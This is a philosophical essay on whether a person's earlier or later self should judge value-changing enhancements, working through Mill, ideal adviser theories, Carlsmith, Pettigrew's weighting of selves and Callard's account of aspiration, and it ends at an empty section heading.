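The test also does not refute Cohen, since he never claims that the present situation is the best one. A mother who would not exchange her son for a better-behaved boy, or for a worse one, does not have to believe that he is the best possible child, because she loves him in particular. So the test is useful against someone who predicts that Ana's new values would make things worse, but not against someone who only wants to keep what she has.

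Another bias could distort the choice even if Ana has no special attachment to the status quo. In 2024, Zoh, Paul and Crockett studied evaluability bias in judgments about transformative options. This is the tendency to give too little weight to features that are hard to evaluate. In an earlier experiment by Christopher Hsee, people who saw only one of two used dictionaries offered more for the one with 10,000 entries and a perfect cover than for the one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Without a comparison, they did not know whether 10,000 entries was a lot. When people saw both dictionaries, they offered more for the larger one.

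Ana knows what an evening with her friend is worth to her, but she has never experienced anything like an evening of magnetic beauty. She may therefore undervalue the second, even if thousands of recipients have described it. This is a reason to check her estimate of what she would gain, but it doesn't settle whose values should determine how much she gives up for it.

### What the view implies about puberty

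Puberty is probably the closest familiar equivalent to the pleasure implant. Hormones give a child a powerful new desire for things whose appeal he cannot yet feel, and they do so without his consent. Suppose a ten-year-old boy finds kissing disgusting, loves his toys and has noticed that his older brother no longer plays. If someone offered him what Agar calls a Peter Pan pill, which would keep him a child forever, his present values would give him good reason to take it.

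Agar thinks taking the pill would be a mistake. In the letter to Danaher, he argues that adults have rational capacities that children lack. Parents should not let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, because the future adult will be better informed and might reject the choice. But a much more intelligent Ana could claim the same authority over the present Ana. Agar accepts this for adults who expect to undergo radical enhancement and denies it for those who do not. This does not help Ana, because she is still deciding whether to take the pill.

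Agar also observes that most children want to grow up. He grants that a child could escape the authority of his adult self by resolving not to grow up. That seems wrong, since most parents would take the pill away from that child too.

His remaining argument, as Davies reports it, is that adulthood brings a long period of fairly stable interests, which makes up for what is "a bit tragic about growing up". Someone who kept enhancing herself might never reach such a period. Davies agrees that stability is valuable but sees no reason why it must come at the present human stage. He compares endless enhancement to a walk along a beach that gets slightly better with every step. Walkers have to stop somewhere to enjoy the beach, but they can choose any spot.

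The comparison with puberty counts against treating present values as decisive, but it supports some enhancements more than others. Adults have authority over children because their judgment has matured, not simply because they have sexual desires. Greater intelligence might similarly improve Ana's judgment, whereas the pleasure implant would give her only a new desire.

The boy can also watch his parents and his brother to see what adults are like. Blackford points out that nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, so people considering it have no such role models. He recommends reaching radical enhancement through a series of moderate ones, with a chance to reassess after each.

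## The view that the enhanced person is the better judge

Reassessing after each enhancement helps only if the person who has just had it can judge it well. One reason to think she can is that she has experienced life before and after the change. A year after her operation, Ana will know what life is like with and without a magnetic sense. Her friend knows only life without one, and so does Ana while she is still deciding.

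In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill left the comparison of two pleasures to people who have experienced both. He held that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends, but that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. By his test, if all or almost all of these judges decidedly prefer one pleasure, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable one. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, its quality is so much higher that quantity hardly matters. When the judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill allowed no appeal from their verdict because he thought nobody else could make the comparison, just as only people who have felt two pains can tell which is sharper.

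Mill concluded that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". A fool may disagree, but he knows only his own side of the question, while Socrates knows both. If Ana's friend tells her she wasted her money on the implant, he is in the fool's position, however clever he is.

### What a competent judge must still be able to enjoy

Mill relies on judges who are "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying" both higher and lower pleasures, not just people who have experienced both at some time. He needed this condition because many people start out with noble enthusiasms and sink into indolence as they get older, so they seem to prefer the lower pleasures after trying both. Mill replied that they had not chosen the lower pleasures over the higher ones, because their capacity for nobler feelings, "a very tender plant", had died from lack of use before they devoted themselves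 to the lower pleasures.

The same thing could happen to Ana. Suppose she has the pleasure implant, spends most evenings at the tram depot, and reports after a year that concerts bore her. She may have compared the two and found concerts worse, or the implant may have dulled her response to music, in which case she is no longer a competent judge. She would prefer the depot either way, so relying on her judgment would require separate evidence that she can still enjoy a concert.

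Without such evidence, either side can dismiss anyone whose testimony it dislikes. Enthusiasts can say that a woman who had her implant removed never learned to appreciate it, and critics can say that people who kept theirs can no longer appreciate anything else. The panel should at least include people who had the implant removed, since they too have lived both with and without it.

Mill also limited his judges to deciding which of two pleasures, or two ways of living, is more agreeable, "apart from its moral attributes and from its consequences". So even if Ana is a perfect judge of whether magnetic beauty is more enjoyable than music, it does not follow that the residents should pay for longer cables.

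### Values people may already be disposed to hold

In the early 2000s, Nick Bostrom made a related argument in *Transhumanist Values* about values that no human has yet experienced. Chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions, philosophy or friendships, and he argues that much greater minds might similarly find things worthwhile that we cannot understand. He thinks this possibility gives us a reason to explore the ways of living open to such minds. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, rejects the claim that posthuman life would be better than ours, calling it the centerpiece of the liberal transhumanist case.

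Someone who shares Agar's worries could object that Bostrom is asking people to abandon their own values for a stranger's. Bostrom replies with David Lewis's 1989 dispositional theory of value. On this theory, as Bostrom describes it, something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. The second "want" is needed because people can have desires they would rather not have, as many smokers do.

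Something can therefore be a value for Ana today even if she lacks the senses or intelligence to appreciate it, and so neither wants it nor wants to want it. The enhanced Ana would then be a better judge of what the unenhanced Ana already values. Bostrom concludes that people can explore posthuman values without giving up their present ones, since some posthuman values may be present values that they do not yet understand.

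This only works if the disposition is already there. Sugar in a dry bowl is soluble because, with its present structure, it would dissolve in water. A windowpane would bend if someone replaced the glass with rubber, but that does not make glass flexible. The compass implant seems closer to putting sugar in water, since it would only give Ana's love of beauty a new object. The pleasure implant seems closer to replacing the glass, because the surgeons would be adding the response itself. A large increase in intelligence is harder to classify, because it could both help Ana see more of what she already cares about and change how she responds to it.

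### Asking a fully informed version of oneself

Even an enhanced Ana would know only the lives she had led. Ideal adviser theories therefore appeal to an imaginary Ana who knows everything relevant about every life open to her. According to these theories, what is good for Ana is what this adviser would want for her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the approach to Mill's competent judges and names Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among philosophers who developed or endorsed versions of it.

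These philosophers appeal to informed desires because actual desires are often mistaken. In one of Sobel's examples, a person does not want to eat pineapple but would love it if she tried it. Pineapple could still be good for her despite her lack of interest. Railton adds that the adviser should consider what to want for the person in her actual situation. An adviser who can sense every magnetic field does not need a map, but she would want the unenhanced Ana to carry one.

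On these theories, the adviser's preference makes something good for Ana. David Enoch objects that this leaves no reason to have an adviser. We charge a watch's battery because there is a fact about what time it is, and a working watch is more likely to show the right time. If the time were whatever the watch displayed, a slow watch would be as good as any other. Similarly, if Ana's desires make things good for her, Enoch sees no reason to correct them first unless the corrected desires could track an independent truth about what is good for her.

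Sobel answers that the adviser needs information so that her preferences are about what the options are really like. He compares this to a careful ice cream tasting, where the organizers might have people cleanse their palates between flavors, make sure they are equally hungry for each one, and vary the order. These steps ensure that people are responding to the ice cream and not, for example, to toothpaste. The organizers don't have to assume that there is a correct favorite flavor.

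This is a good reason to ask someone who has had the compass implant, since she knows what it is like and Ana does not. But a taste test is also fair only if none of the flavors changes the taster's preferences. If the vanilla contained a drug that made people love vanilla, the organizers would throw out the results, even if the tasters now knew its taste well.

### Whether one person can appreciate every life

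Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole ideal adviser approach is "unworkable". *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of his argument on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two ways the adviser could get to know different lives from the inside.

The adviser could live these lives one after another and remember them all. But memories of one life affect what the next is like. If she spent ten years with a magnetic sense and then ten without it, she would miss it during the second ten. The unenhanced Ana does not miss it, so the adviser would not have experienced Ana's life.

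Alternatively, the adviser could forget each life before starting the next, and get all her memories back at the end. This would let her live the unenhanced life as Ana does. But while she lived each life, she would judge by the tastes that went with it, and her verdicts might conflict. Once her memories returned, she would need another set of tastes to decide between them, and it is not obvious where those would come from.

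Connie Rosati made a similar argument in 1995. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Living either life would change the person's tastes, whereas choosing licorice ice cream over peach would not. Only a sensitive person can fully appreciate the sympathetic life, and only an insensitive person can fully appreciate the obtuse one. Rosati thinks an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer either.

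Defenders have several replies. *Against utilitarianism* reports that Stephen Campbell would have the adviser compare lives in pairs, and would accept a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. One commenter on the outline points out that some comparisons are easy. If Alice spends a day reading a good book and Bob spends it being beaten up by angry baboons, we can tell whose day was better without merging their personalities. Another commenter suggests that if equally well-informed versions of a person would recommend different lives, perhaps neither life is better.

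Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that an ideal adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also notes that her arguments do not apply to a more modest theory, in which the adviser knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. This theory may work for ordinary choices, but it does not help with a new sense. If "capable" means capable with her present brain, the adviser cannot know what magnetism feels like. If it means capable after surgery, the theory's defenders have to explain why a brain that Ana does not have should determine what is good for her.

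These objections are weaker against the enhanced Ana than against an all-knowing adviser. She has to compare only two lives of her own, and with the compass implant her personality may be much the same in both. A person who gains a sense and keeps her old tastes can probably say something useful about whether she is better off. Her judgment is harder to trust when she would need different tastes to appreciate each life, as she might with the pleasure implant.

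In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, not on how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. This helps the enhanced Ana, because it makes it irrelevant that her friend and her earlier self would have hated her life. But by the same principle, if she now looks back on her years without magnetism as drab, that does not make them worse than they seemed at the time. Both before and after the enhancement, Ana is an authority on the life she is leading, but not on how the two lives compare.

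Rosati also objects that even a perfect adviser might have no authority over the person she advises. She thinks something can be good for a person only if it connects with what that person cares about. For example, a tactless woman may hurt people by listing their faults. Her adviser must be able to empathize with those people to understand how this hurts them, but the woman herself may lack empathy, so the adviser's wishes may not move her. Norlin says that someone who hates chocolate does not have to order black bottom pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

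This objection assumes that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) rejects that assumption and argues that all five of Rosati's arguments for it fail. If he is right, magnetic beauty might be good for Ana even though she cannot care about it yet, but she would still want a reason to believe that it is. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggests more modestly that the adviser can take into account a person's ideals about what kind of person to be, since these are among her motives. Ana's wish to remain a good friend would then help determine the advice. However, the pleasure implant could weaken that ideal, and the enhanced Ana might leave it out of her advice.

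### What the enhanced person may no longer understand

The philosopher Olivia Bailey argued in 2023 that a person can lose two kinds of knowledge about her past when her sensibility changes. A sensibility is the emotional outlook that makes some things strike a person as beautiful, funny or awful. If Bailey is right, the enhanced Ana might not know what her old life was like, even though she lived it.

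An enhanced person may misremember how things used to feel, because people partly reconstruct past emotions from what they think now. The psychologist Linda Levine and her colleagues found that the more people had changed their assessment of an event since it happened, the less accurately they remembered their feelings about it. They usually remembered whether a feeling had been pleasant or unpleasant, but misremembered how strong it was. An enhanced Ana who now finds concerts dull might therefore recall that she used to enjoy them, but underestimate how much.

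The other loss can occur even if her memory is perfect. As a child, Bailey loved ornate rococo paintings, but she now prefers symmetry and plain forms. She remembers admiring Fragonard's *The Swing*, but the frills that once delighted her now put her off. She can no longer see the painting as beautiful, so she no longer understands why admiration seemed the right response. Many people have the same experience with their old clothes or boyfriends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that adults marvel that they ever believed in Santa Claus.

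This matters for Mill's test because a judge who can't see what was good about one of the options is likely to underrate it. If Ana says she remembers her evenings with her friend perfectly well but can't think what she saw in them, we have reason to doubt her comparison.

Bailey does not claim that every change has this effect. Nostalgia would make little sense if people entirely forgot how their old enthusiasms felt. Some people also move between social worlds and keep a separate sense of humor for each. An enhancement that added a sensibility without overwriting the old one would leave Ana much better able to compare the two. She could also write down beforehand what she valued about her life and why, and later check her memories against the record. But the record would be of limited use against the second kind of loss, because she could read that an evening had been wonderful, believe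 it, and still be unable to see why.

### Choosing among possible advisers

Even if Ana could avoid all these losses, she could become many different people by learning more, and they might disagree. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. He says that their appeal is a bit like happiness, but that he can't explain it to the present Joe. Asked whether the patterns are conscious, he says that the closest short answer is no. He insists that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

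Galaxy Joe's extra information may not make him right. If facts about the world do not determine what people should want for its own sake, more facts may not either. The order in which someone learns things could also matter. Ana might build her life around magnetic beauty if she gets the compass implant at twenty-five, but find magnetic fields crude compared with Bach if she gets it at sixty, after decades as a violinist. Both versions of her would have lived with and without the sense, and it is not clear which of them should advise the Ana who is sitting in the clinic.

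Some ways of gaining information look like ways of being manipulated. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hadn't read it would call the effect brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. Proponents of a theory that appeals to a fully informed self therefore have to decide whether that self has read the novel.

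Ana could try to settle such questions by her present views about which influences to trust. But those views may conflict with each other or be mistaken, which is why she wanted an adviser. If she consults her idealized views instead, she must already know which idealization to use. An adviser's approval of the process that created her is not enough either. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could approve of the brainwashing because it led her to pursue paperclips. The same difficulty applies to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be.

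The possible advisers might agree on much. Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible version of himself would want to spend his resources eating bricks, so he can be confident this would be a mistake. But he doubts the advisers agree on everything, so he concludes that people must choose which to trust and how much. He has more trust in an imaginary "ghost" of himself that can travel anywhere and watch other people's lives up close but is not much smarter than he is. This is partly because he can still understand it. By this standard, Ana has more reason to listen to herself with a compass implant than to a version of herself that no human could understand.

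### The contamination problem

Even if Ana understands her adviser, the adviser could be as unreliable a witness as one of Agar's contented pod people. A change that installs a value may also install approval of it, and the person's approval is then poor evidence that the value is good. This contamination problem goes beyond the losses Bailey describes, because it could arise even if Ana remembered and understood her old life perfectly.

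How much her approval is worth depends on whether she would have disapproved of a bad value. Suppose her friend initially thinks there is a 50% chance that magnetic patterns are worth caring about for their own sake. Suppose also that people with the compass implant come to approve of caring about them 90% of the time if the patterns are worth it, and 30% of the time if they are not. When Ana tells him that she approves, he should raise his estimate:

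(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%

Now suppose the pleasure implant makes 90% of recipients approve whether or not the patterns are worth caring about. The calculation becomes 0.45 / 0.90, or 50%, the same as his starting estimate. He has learned that the implant works, but nothing about magnetic patterns. A thousand satisfied recipients would not help, since the implant would have produced their approval in the same way.

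One test for contamination is to ask whether the surgeons could have set the device to make Ana just as devoted to the hum of a refrigerator. If so, her devotion to the patterns is little evidence of their value. Carlsmith considers a similar test for persuasion, which treats an influence as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. But he notes that people would also have become attached to a different hometown or family if they had grown up with it, and few of us think our love for our families is therefore a mistake. So contamination means we need some other reason to think a new value is good, but it does not show that the value is bad.

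The calculation assumes there is a fact about whether the patterns are worth caring about. Someone who thinks Ana's own attitudes make things valuable for her will deny this, and may say that nothing has gone wrong if she approves. But then a surgeon could make anything good for her by making her approve of it. Most people who hold such theories want to exclude brainwashing, so they have to decide which changes leave her attitudes her own, and the enhanced Ana cannot settle that by approving of the change.

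Longer reflection may not help her either, if the implant has altered the standards she uses to reflect. If it changed only her desires and not her standards, her approval or disapproval of those desires would be worth considering. She might, for example, crave the depot and wish that she did not. How often a changed drive also changes a person's approval of it is an empirical question, and clinical cases provide some evidence.

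## The view that earlier and later selves should share the decision

The unenhanced Ana does not know what she would gain from the pleasure implant, and the enhanced Ana may approve of it only because it has changed her. Ana could give both selves a say in the decision. Pettigrew proposed a way to do this in his paper on transformative experience and developed it in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). He had spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected parenthood to change what he valued. In a later blog post, he describes a person as a "corporate entity", a collection of selves with different values; on this view, Ana's problem resembles that of a committee whose members disagree.

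### The weighted sum

Each of Ana's selves has her own utility, called a local utility, for any life Ana might lead. To find the value Ana should use when she decides, she multiplies each local utility by a weight and adds the results:

U(L) = w₁u₁(L) + w₂u₂(L) + … + wₙuₙ(L)

Here L is a whole life that could follow from Ana's choice, and U(L) is the value she should give it. The selves in that life are numbered from 1 to n in order of time. u₁(L) is the first self's local utility for L, w₁ is the weight Ana gives that self, and the later selves' utilities and weights are written the same way, up to uₙ(L) and wₙ. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

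Suppose for simplicity that each life contains only two selves, one before the date of the operation and one after, and that w is the weight of the later one. If Ana stays as she is, both selves rate her life at 6:

U(no implant) = (1 − w) × 6 + w × 6 = 6

If she gets the implant, the earlier self rates the resulting life at 3 and the enhanced self rates it at 9:

U(implant) = (1 − w) × 3 + w × 9 = 3 + 6w

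This is more than 6 only if w is more than one half. Ana should have the operation if she gives her later self more than half the weight, and otherwise she should not.

On this view, each self rates the whole life, including the parts she does not live through. Pettigrew uses the example of a novelist to reject a simpler rule, which adds up how much each self likes her own moment. While the novelist is writing, she cares only about having finished a book, and once she has finished she will stop caring. She never has what she wants at the time she wants it, so under the simpler rule she should not write. But it seems rational for her to work towards something she values.

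Each self also rates only the life she belongs to, so the enhanced Ana's opinion of the unenhanced life is not counted, even if she says she would hate to go back. Pettigrew therefore rejects the common argument "I'll be glad I did it, so I'll do it". He imagines a cafeteria with two menus. The first starts with a pill that makes diners love both lemon sorbet and chocolate ice cream, but the ice cream more, and then serves the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes them hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and then serves the ice cream. Only diners who choose the second menu will prefer the dessert they got, yet the first menu is obviously better. Likewise, the enhanced Ana may be glad she had the operation, but that does not settle how good her life is.

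Pettigrew combines the selves' values in this way but not their beliefs. Beliefs share the aim of being accurate, so no self can complain if Ana uses her own best-informed estimate of the risks of surgery, but a self could complain if Ana ignored what that self wanted. Someone who thinks there is a fact about whether magnetic patterns are worth caring about may not accept this contrast. On that view, the two Anas disagree about a fact, and evidence should settle the disagreement.

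### Putting two selves on one scale

The standard method for assigning the numbers 3, 6 and 9, due to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. It assigns 0 to the worst outcome Ana can think of and 10 to the best. If she would be indifferent between life with the implant and a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, her utility for life with the implant is 9.

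But the choice of 0 and 10 was arbitrary, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are equally good scales for temperature. If we had used 0 and 5 for the enhanced Ana, her 9 would have been 4.5, and the calculation would have gone differently:

U(implant) = (1 − w) × 3 + w × 4.5 = 3 + 1.5w

Even if Ana gives all the weight to her later self, the implant's total is only 4.5, so it can never beat 6. The enhanced Ana's preferences are the same as before. The verdict therefore depends on how strong her desires are compared with the unenhanced Ana's, which we can't learn from either woman's choices between gambles.

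The selves must also agree on a zero point, not only on the size of a unit. Suppose we subtract 4 from all the enhanced Ana's utilities. Her 9 becomes 5, and the implant's total becomes 3 + 2w, which also never reaches 6. In an ordinary committee, this wouldn't change the ranking, because each member rates every option and all the options would drop by the same amount. But the enhanced Ana exists only in the life with the implant, so only that life's total drops.

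Pettigrew examines several ways to compare the selves on one scale. One comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who suggested that a person could imagine being each of the people concerned and compare their situations. Ana would then have to imagine being her enhanced self, which she may be unable to do.

Another proposal gives everyone's worst possible outcome the value 0 and everyone's best the value 1. Pettigrew objects that a man with a dark imagination could raise his utility for lemon ice cream just by thinking of worse and worse tortures, because each one would become the new zero. An enhancement could have the opposite effect. If a magnetic sense let Ana imagine joys greater than any she had known, her concerts would score lower on the scale even if she loved them as much as ever.

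Ana could also look for something both selves value equally, such as chocolate ice cream, but this would at most fix the unit of utility, not the zero. The utilities in the formula belong to whole lives, each with or without the implant. If she has come to value having it, her rating of every one of those lives has changed, even if ice cream still adds the same amount to a life as it used to.

In Pettigrew's own solution, *matching intervals*, a person compares the change in how she values one outcome with the gap between her ratings of two outcomes. Suppose the unenhanced Ana rated a life abroad with her friend at 8 and a life abroad alone at 2. After the operation, she judges that the value she places on life with the implant has risen by as much as that old gap of 6. She used to rate it at 3, so she now rates it at 9. A second comparison, about a different outcome, fixes the rest of her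 scale.

Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask, because she doesn't have to sense the absolute strength of a desire. But she has to remember how large the old gap was, and people tend to misremember how strong their past feelings were. She also needs the answer before the operation, when she can get it only from other recipients, whose scales may differ from hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research suggesting that such comparisons are difficult, which looks at how people with disabilities judge their own welfare.

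A rough estimate of the enhanced rating is sometimes enough. If Ana gives her later self three quarters of the weight, the implant is the better choice whenever the enhanced rating is above 7, so she needs to be able to tell 9 from 4.5 but not 8 from 10.

### Actual selves and possible ones

The philosopher R. A. Briggs, who raised this problem of comparison in 2015, also proposed a different approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Briggs would give a person's actual preferences priority over those she would have had if she had chosen differently, but would not give her present preferences priority over her future ones. If Ana turns down the implant, the enhanced Ana never exists, so nobody has to consider her preferences. If Ana accepts it, the enhanced Ana's preferences count even though they come later.

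This seems right about the possible selves Ana will never become. It helps her less while she is still deciding, because her choice determines which preferences she will actually have. If she declines, all her later selves will, like her present self, prefer life without the implant. If she accepts, her earlier and later selves will disagree, and she still has to ask how much each should count.

Paul objects to the comparison with a group. According to the encyclopedia, she argues in her 2022 review of Pettigrew's book that he treats future selves like third parties, when they ought to be fully integrated with the person deciding. A committee member who loses a vote can keep her own opinions, but Ana will have to live as the enhanced woman and want what that woman wants. Even if the votes are divided fairly, she may not see how that could be a life of her own.

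I think the objection shows that the weighted sum leaves out something Ana cares about, but it does not give her another way to choose. Even if she thinks of the enhanced woman as herself, the two still want different things.

### How much each self should count

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts almost no limits on the weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, complains that this limits the theory's practical use, because one can justify either option in most hard cases by choosing suitable weights. An AI system designed to serve Ana throughout her life would also need weights.

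The simplest choice is to count every year of her life equally. Suppose Ana would live to eighty with or without the implant. If she has the operation at thirty, her enhanced selves get 50/80 of the weight, and the implant scores 3 + 6 × 0.625 = 6.75. She should accept it. If she first considers it at sixty, they get only 20/80, the implant scores 4.5, and she should refuse. (This assumes that all her earlier selves rate the implant at 3, although infants have no opinion about it.)

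Pettigrew denies that rationality requires equal weights, partly because they make it too easy to abandon one's values. He describes Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a conservation officer and a police officer. She dislikes the conformity of police work, but studies suggest that police training leads people to value conformity more. She rates the conservation job at 6 both now and later, and the police job at 2 now and 18 later. The police job scores higher overall if her later self gets more than a quarter of the weight. Worse, someone in an oppressive society might get a higher total by learning to love the oppression than by reducing it.

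The pleasure implant makes this problem worse, because the surgeons might be able to turn it up. If they raised the enhanced Ana's rating from 9 to 63, she would need only a twentieth of the weight to win, instead of half. Ana would have more reason to accept an implant that took hold of her more completely.

Pettigrew's remedy is to give more weight to selves whose values are close to one's present values. He bases this on Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about selves to whom we are more strongly connected. As the enhanced Ana's ratings become more extreme, she becomes less like the present Ana, and her weight shrinks. Pettigrew expects the two effects to balance, but this depends on how fast the weight falls. If the enhanced self's rating is u and her weight is w, the weighting favors the implant when w × (u − 3) is more than 3. If w halves each time u − 3 doubles, making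 the implant stronger does not change the result. If w falls more slowly, the weighting will still favor a strong enough implant.

The remedy also entrenches whatever values a person already has. In his earlier paper, Pettigrew noted that it would let a left-wing voter give little weight to the right-wing views they might later hold. But he thought "something has gone wrong" if someone decides against adoption just because their future self as a parent would have very different values.

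Burri illustrates this with two pension savers. Fernando wants to sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign. Fernanda wants the portraits now and knows that she will later prefer to give to charity. If she favors the self most like her present one, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it is reasonable to give more weight to the morally better self, and points out that Pettigrew's framework allows this. But Ana could do this only if she already knew whether a love of magnetic patterns was an improvement.

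The weights can also favor past selves. Pettigrew describes Roshni, who is deciding whether to go to university. Her late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and wanted her to go, and it seems permissible for Roshni to take that wish into account. Pettigrew argues that people may similarly give weight to past selves whose sacrifices benefit them. If the unenhanced Ana worked overtime for years to buy a house near her friend, the enhanced Ana would have some reason not to sell it and move next to the tram depot.

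If Ana always favors her current self, she might pay a lawyer to stop her from selling the house, then pay him again after the operation to undo the arrangement. Giving each self a fixed weight would prevent this, but Pettigrew thinks the only principled fixed weights are equal ones, which could bind her to the wishes of selves she barely recognizes. He also denies that a person is irrational just because someone could exploit her changes of mind. Someone who prefers one musical in the morning and another in the afternoon could lose money by paying to swap tickets, but that does not mean she should have had the same preference all day.

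### Asking which desires one wants to have

Ana might hope to use her second-order preferences, her preferences about what to prefer, to decide how much weight each self gets. Ullmann-Margalit proposed a similar approach. A man who enjoys reality television but wishes he enjoyed Handel would side with the self who listens to Handel.

Pettigrew replies that second-order preferences often change along with the first-order ones. Ana may not want to become someone who loves magnetic patterns, but after the operation she may be glad to be that person. To decide between these two attitudes, she would need third-order preferences, which could change as well, and so on. Pettigrew thinks most people have no preferences above the third level, so Ana would probably run out of higher-order preferences before she could decide.

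He also sees no reason to favor the higher-level desire. The television viewer could end his conflict by learning to like Handel, or by deciding that his wish to like Handel was snobbery. If Ana craves the depot and wishes she did not, she too could give up either the craving or the wish.

### Values the earlier self cannot describe

Aneri can say what her two selves disagree about because she already understands conformity and independence, but Ana may not be able to. Pettigrew found that his formula can give different results depending on how finely a person describes the possible outcomes. He solves this by including in the descriptions everything that any of the person's past, present or possible future selves cares about. Ana's descriptions would then have to include the features of magnetic fields that matter to someone who can feel them, and she has no way to identify those features.

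The omission could change Ana's decision. Suppose recipients of the implant rate their lives at 11 if a favorite magnetic pattern survives and at 1 if it disappears, and that the pattern has survived for 80% of them. Ana uses their average rating, which is (0.8 × 11) + (0.2 × 1) = 9. But the city plans to demolish the tram depot, so her rating would be 1. She has read about the demolition but doesn't know that it matters.

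Villiger notes that some philosophers treat transformative experience as awareness growth, decision theorists' term for becoming able to conceive of new outcomes. Treating an unknown utility as an unknown fact helps when Ana can describe an outcome but does not know its utility, but not when she has not conceived of the outcome at all.

Her other tools also work less well. Matching intervals often rely on comparing an old rating of an outcome with a new one, but Ana has no old rating of a life in which a particular pattern survives. Pettigrew measures how similar two selves are by comparing the utilities they give to the outcomes the present self thinks possible. Ana can make this comparison for things she already understands, such as whether the enhanced woman would still visit her friend or keep her promises to the residents. This might be enough to identify a later self she should not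 trust, but it would not tell her how much weight to give a woman who keeps all her old commitments and also loves something the present Ana cannot describe.

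## The view that the way values change decides their authority

Some philosophers think a new value has authority if the person acquired it in a good way. On this view, the authority of the enhanced Ana's love of magnetic patterns depends on how she came to love them. Neither the unenhanced nor the enhanced Ana is the judge simply because she came earlier or later.

Two people might come to love classical music in different ways. One is bored by it at first but spends three years taking classes and going to concerts. The other is indifferent to it until a surgeon alters her brain overnight. They may then enjoy the same recordings equally, but many people would say that only the first woman's love of music is her own achievement.

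### Working toward a value one barely grasps

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, explains the difference by way of a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson:

1. If a new value follows from values a person already has, she has only worked out what she was committed to all along.
2. If it does not follow from them, it came to her by accident or from outside, so acquiring it was not her own doing.
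3. So nobody can give herself a truly new value.

Callard thinks the argument wrongly assumes that the later self's values must get their authority from the earlier self's. The music student treats the future music lover as the standard and herself as an imperfect version of that person. In Callard's terms, the earlier self is "not the lender but the borrower of normative authority". So Callard sides with the later self, but only when the earlier self was working to become her, which the woman who woke up enthralled had not been doing.

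The student also needs reasons to continue before she loves music. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that such a person acts on a special kind of reason, knowing that her appreciation is defective and wanting to improve it. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she describes these reasons as having two faces, one appealing to what the student wants now, perhaps a good grade or an air of sophistication, and the other to the love of music she hopes to have. The student is embarrassed that the grade still matters to her. She may pinch herself to stay awake at the symphony, which a music lover would not need to do. The pinching makes sense only as a step toward listening without it.

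The student cannot yet tell whether she is listening well, so she relies on teachers, though less as she improves. Callard contrasts her with a patient, who can leave the medicine to a doctor because she already knows she wants to be cured.

A good process of change can leave someone with values far from those she began with. Callard borrows the image of Neurath's boat, which its sailors have to rebuild while at sea. They could gradually turn a rowboat into a warship without ever stepping off it.

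### What effort can show

Callard told Marshall that nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiring is a kind of learning and people cannot learn what is not so. Suppose Ana has worked for years to appreciate magnetic patterns. On Callard's view, her effort counts as aspiration only if the patterns have value. A friend who wants to know whether the patterns are worth loving would therefore have to answer that question before calling Ana's effort aspiration.

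Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, worries that this restriction makes the account too moralistic. Callard denies that anyone can aspire to be a gangster, since there is nothing of value there to learn. Thomason asks about Motörhead, whose singer wanted it to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. The band could practice for years with that aim, and success could be good even if it is hard to say what would be good about it. Similarly, magnetic patterns could have value even if it is hard to say what that value is.

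Thomason also doubts that we can easily tell aspiring from pretending. Someone who wants to like yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so. And many changes involve no aspiration. A person who gets up early because it is her only time to exercise may discover that she has become a morning person. She never set out to be one, but it would be odd to tell her that her love of mornings has no authority, so aspiration cannot be the only good route to new values.

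Effort does provide some evidence. A student who spends three years on music has many chances to decide that it isn't worthwhile, whereas surgery may have produced the other woman's approval along with her enjoyment. But effort can also mislead people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that people persist longer with failing projects they have already invested in, and often value an option more after choosing it.

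### Conditions for a good route

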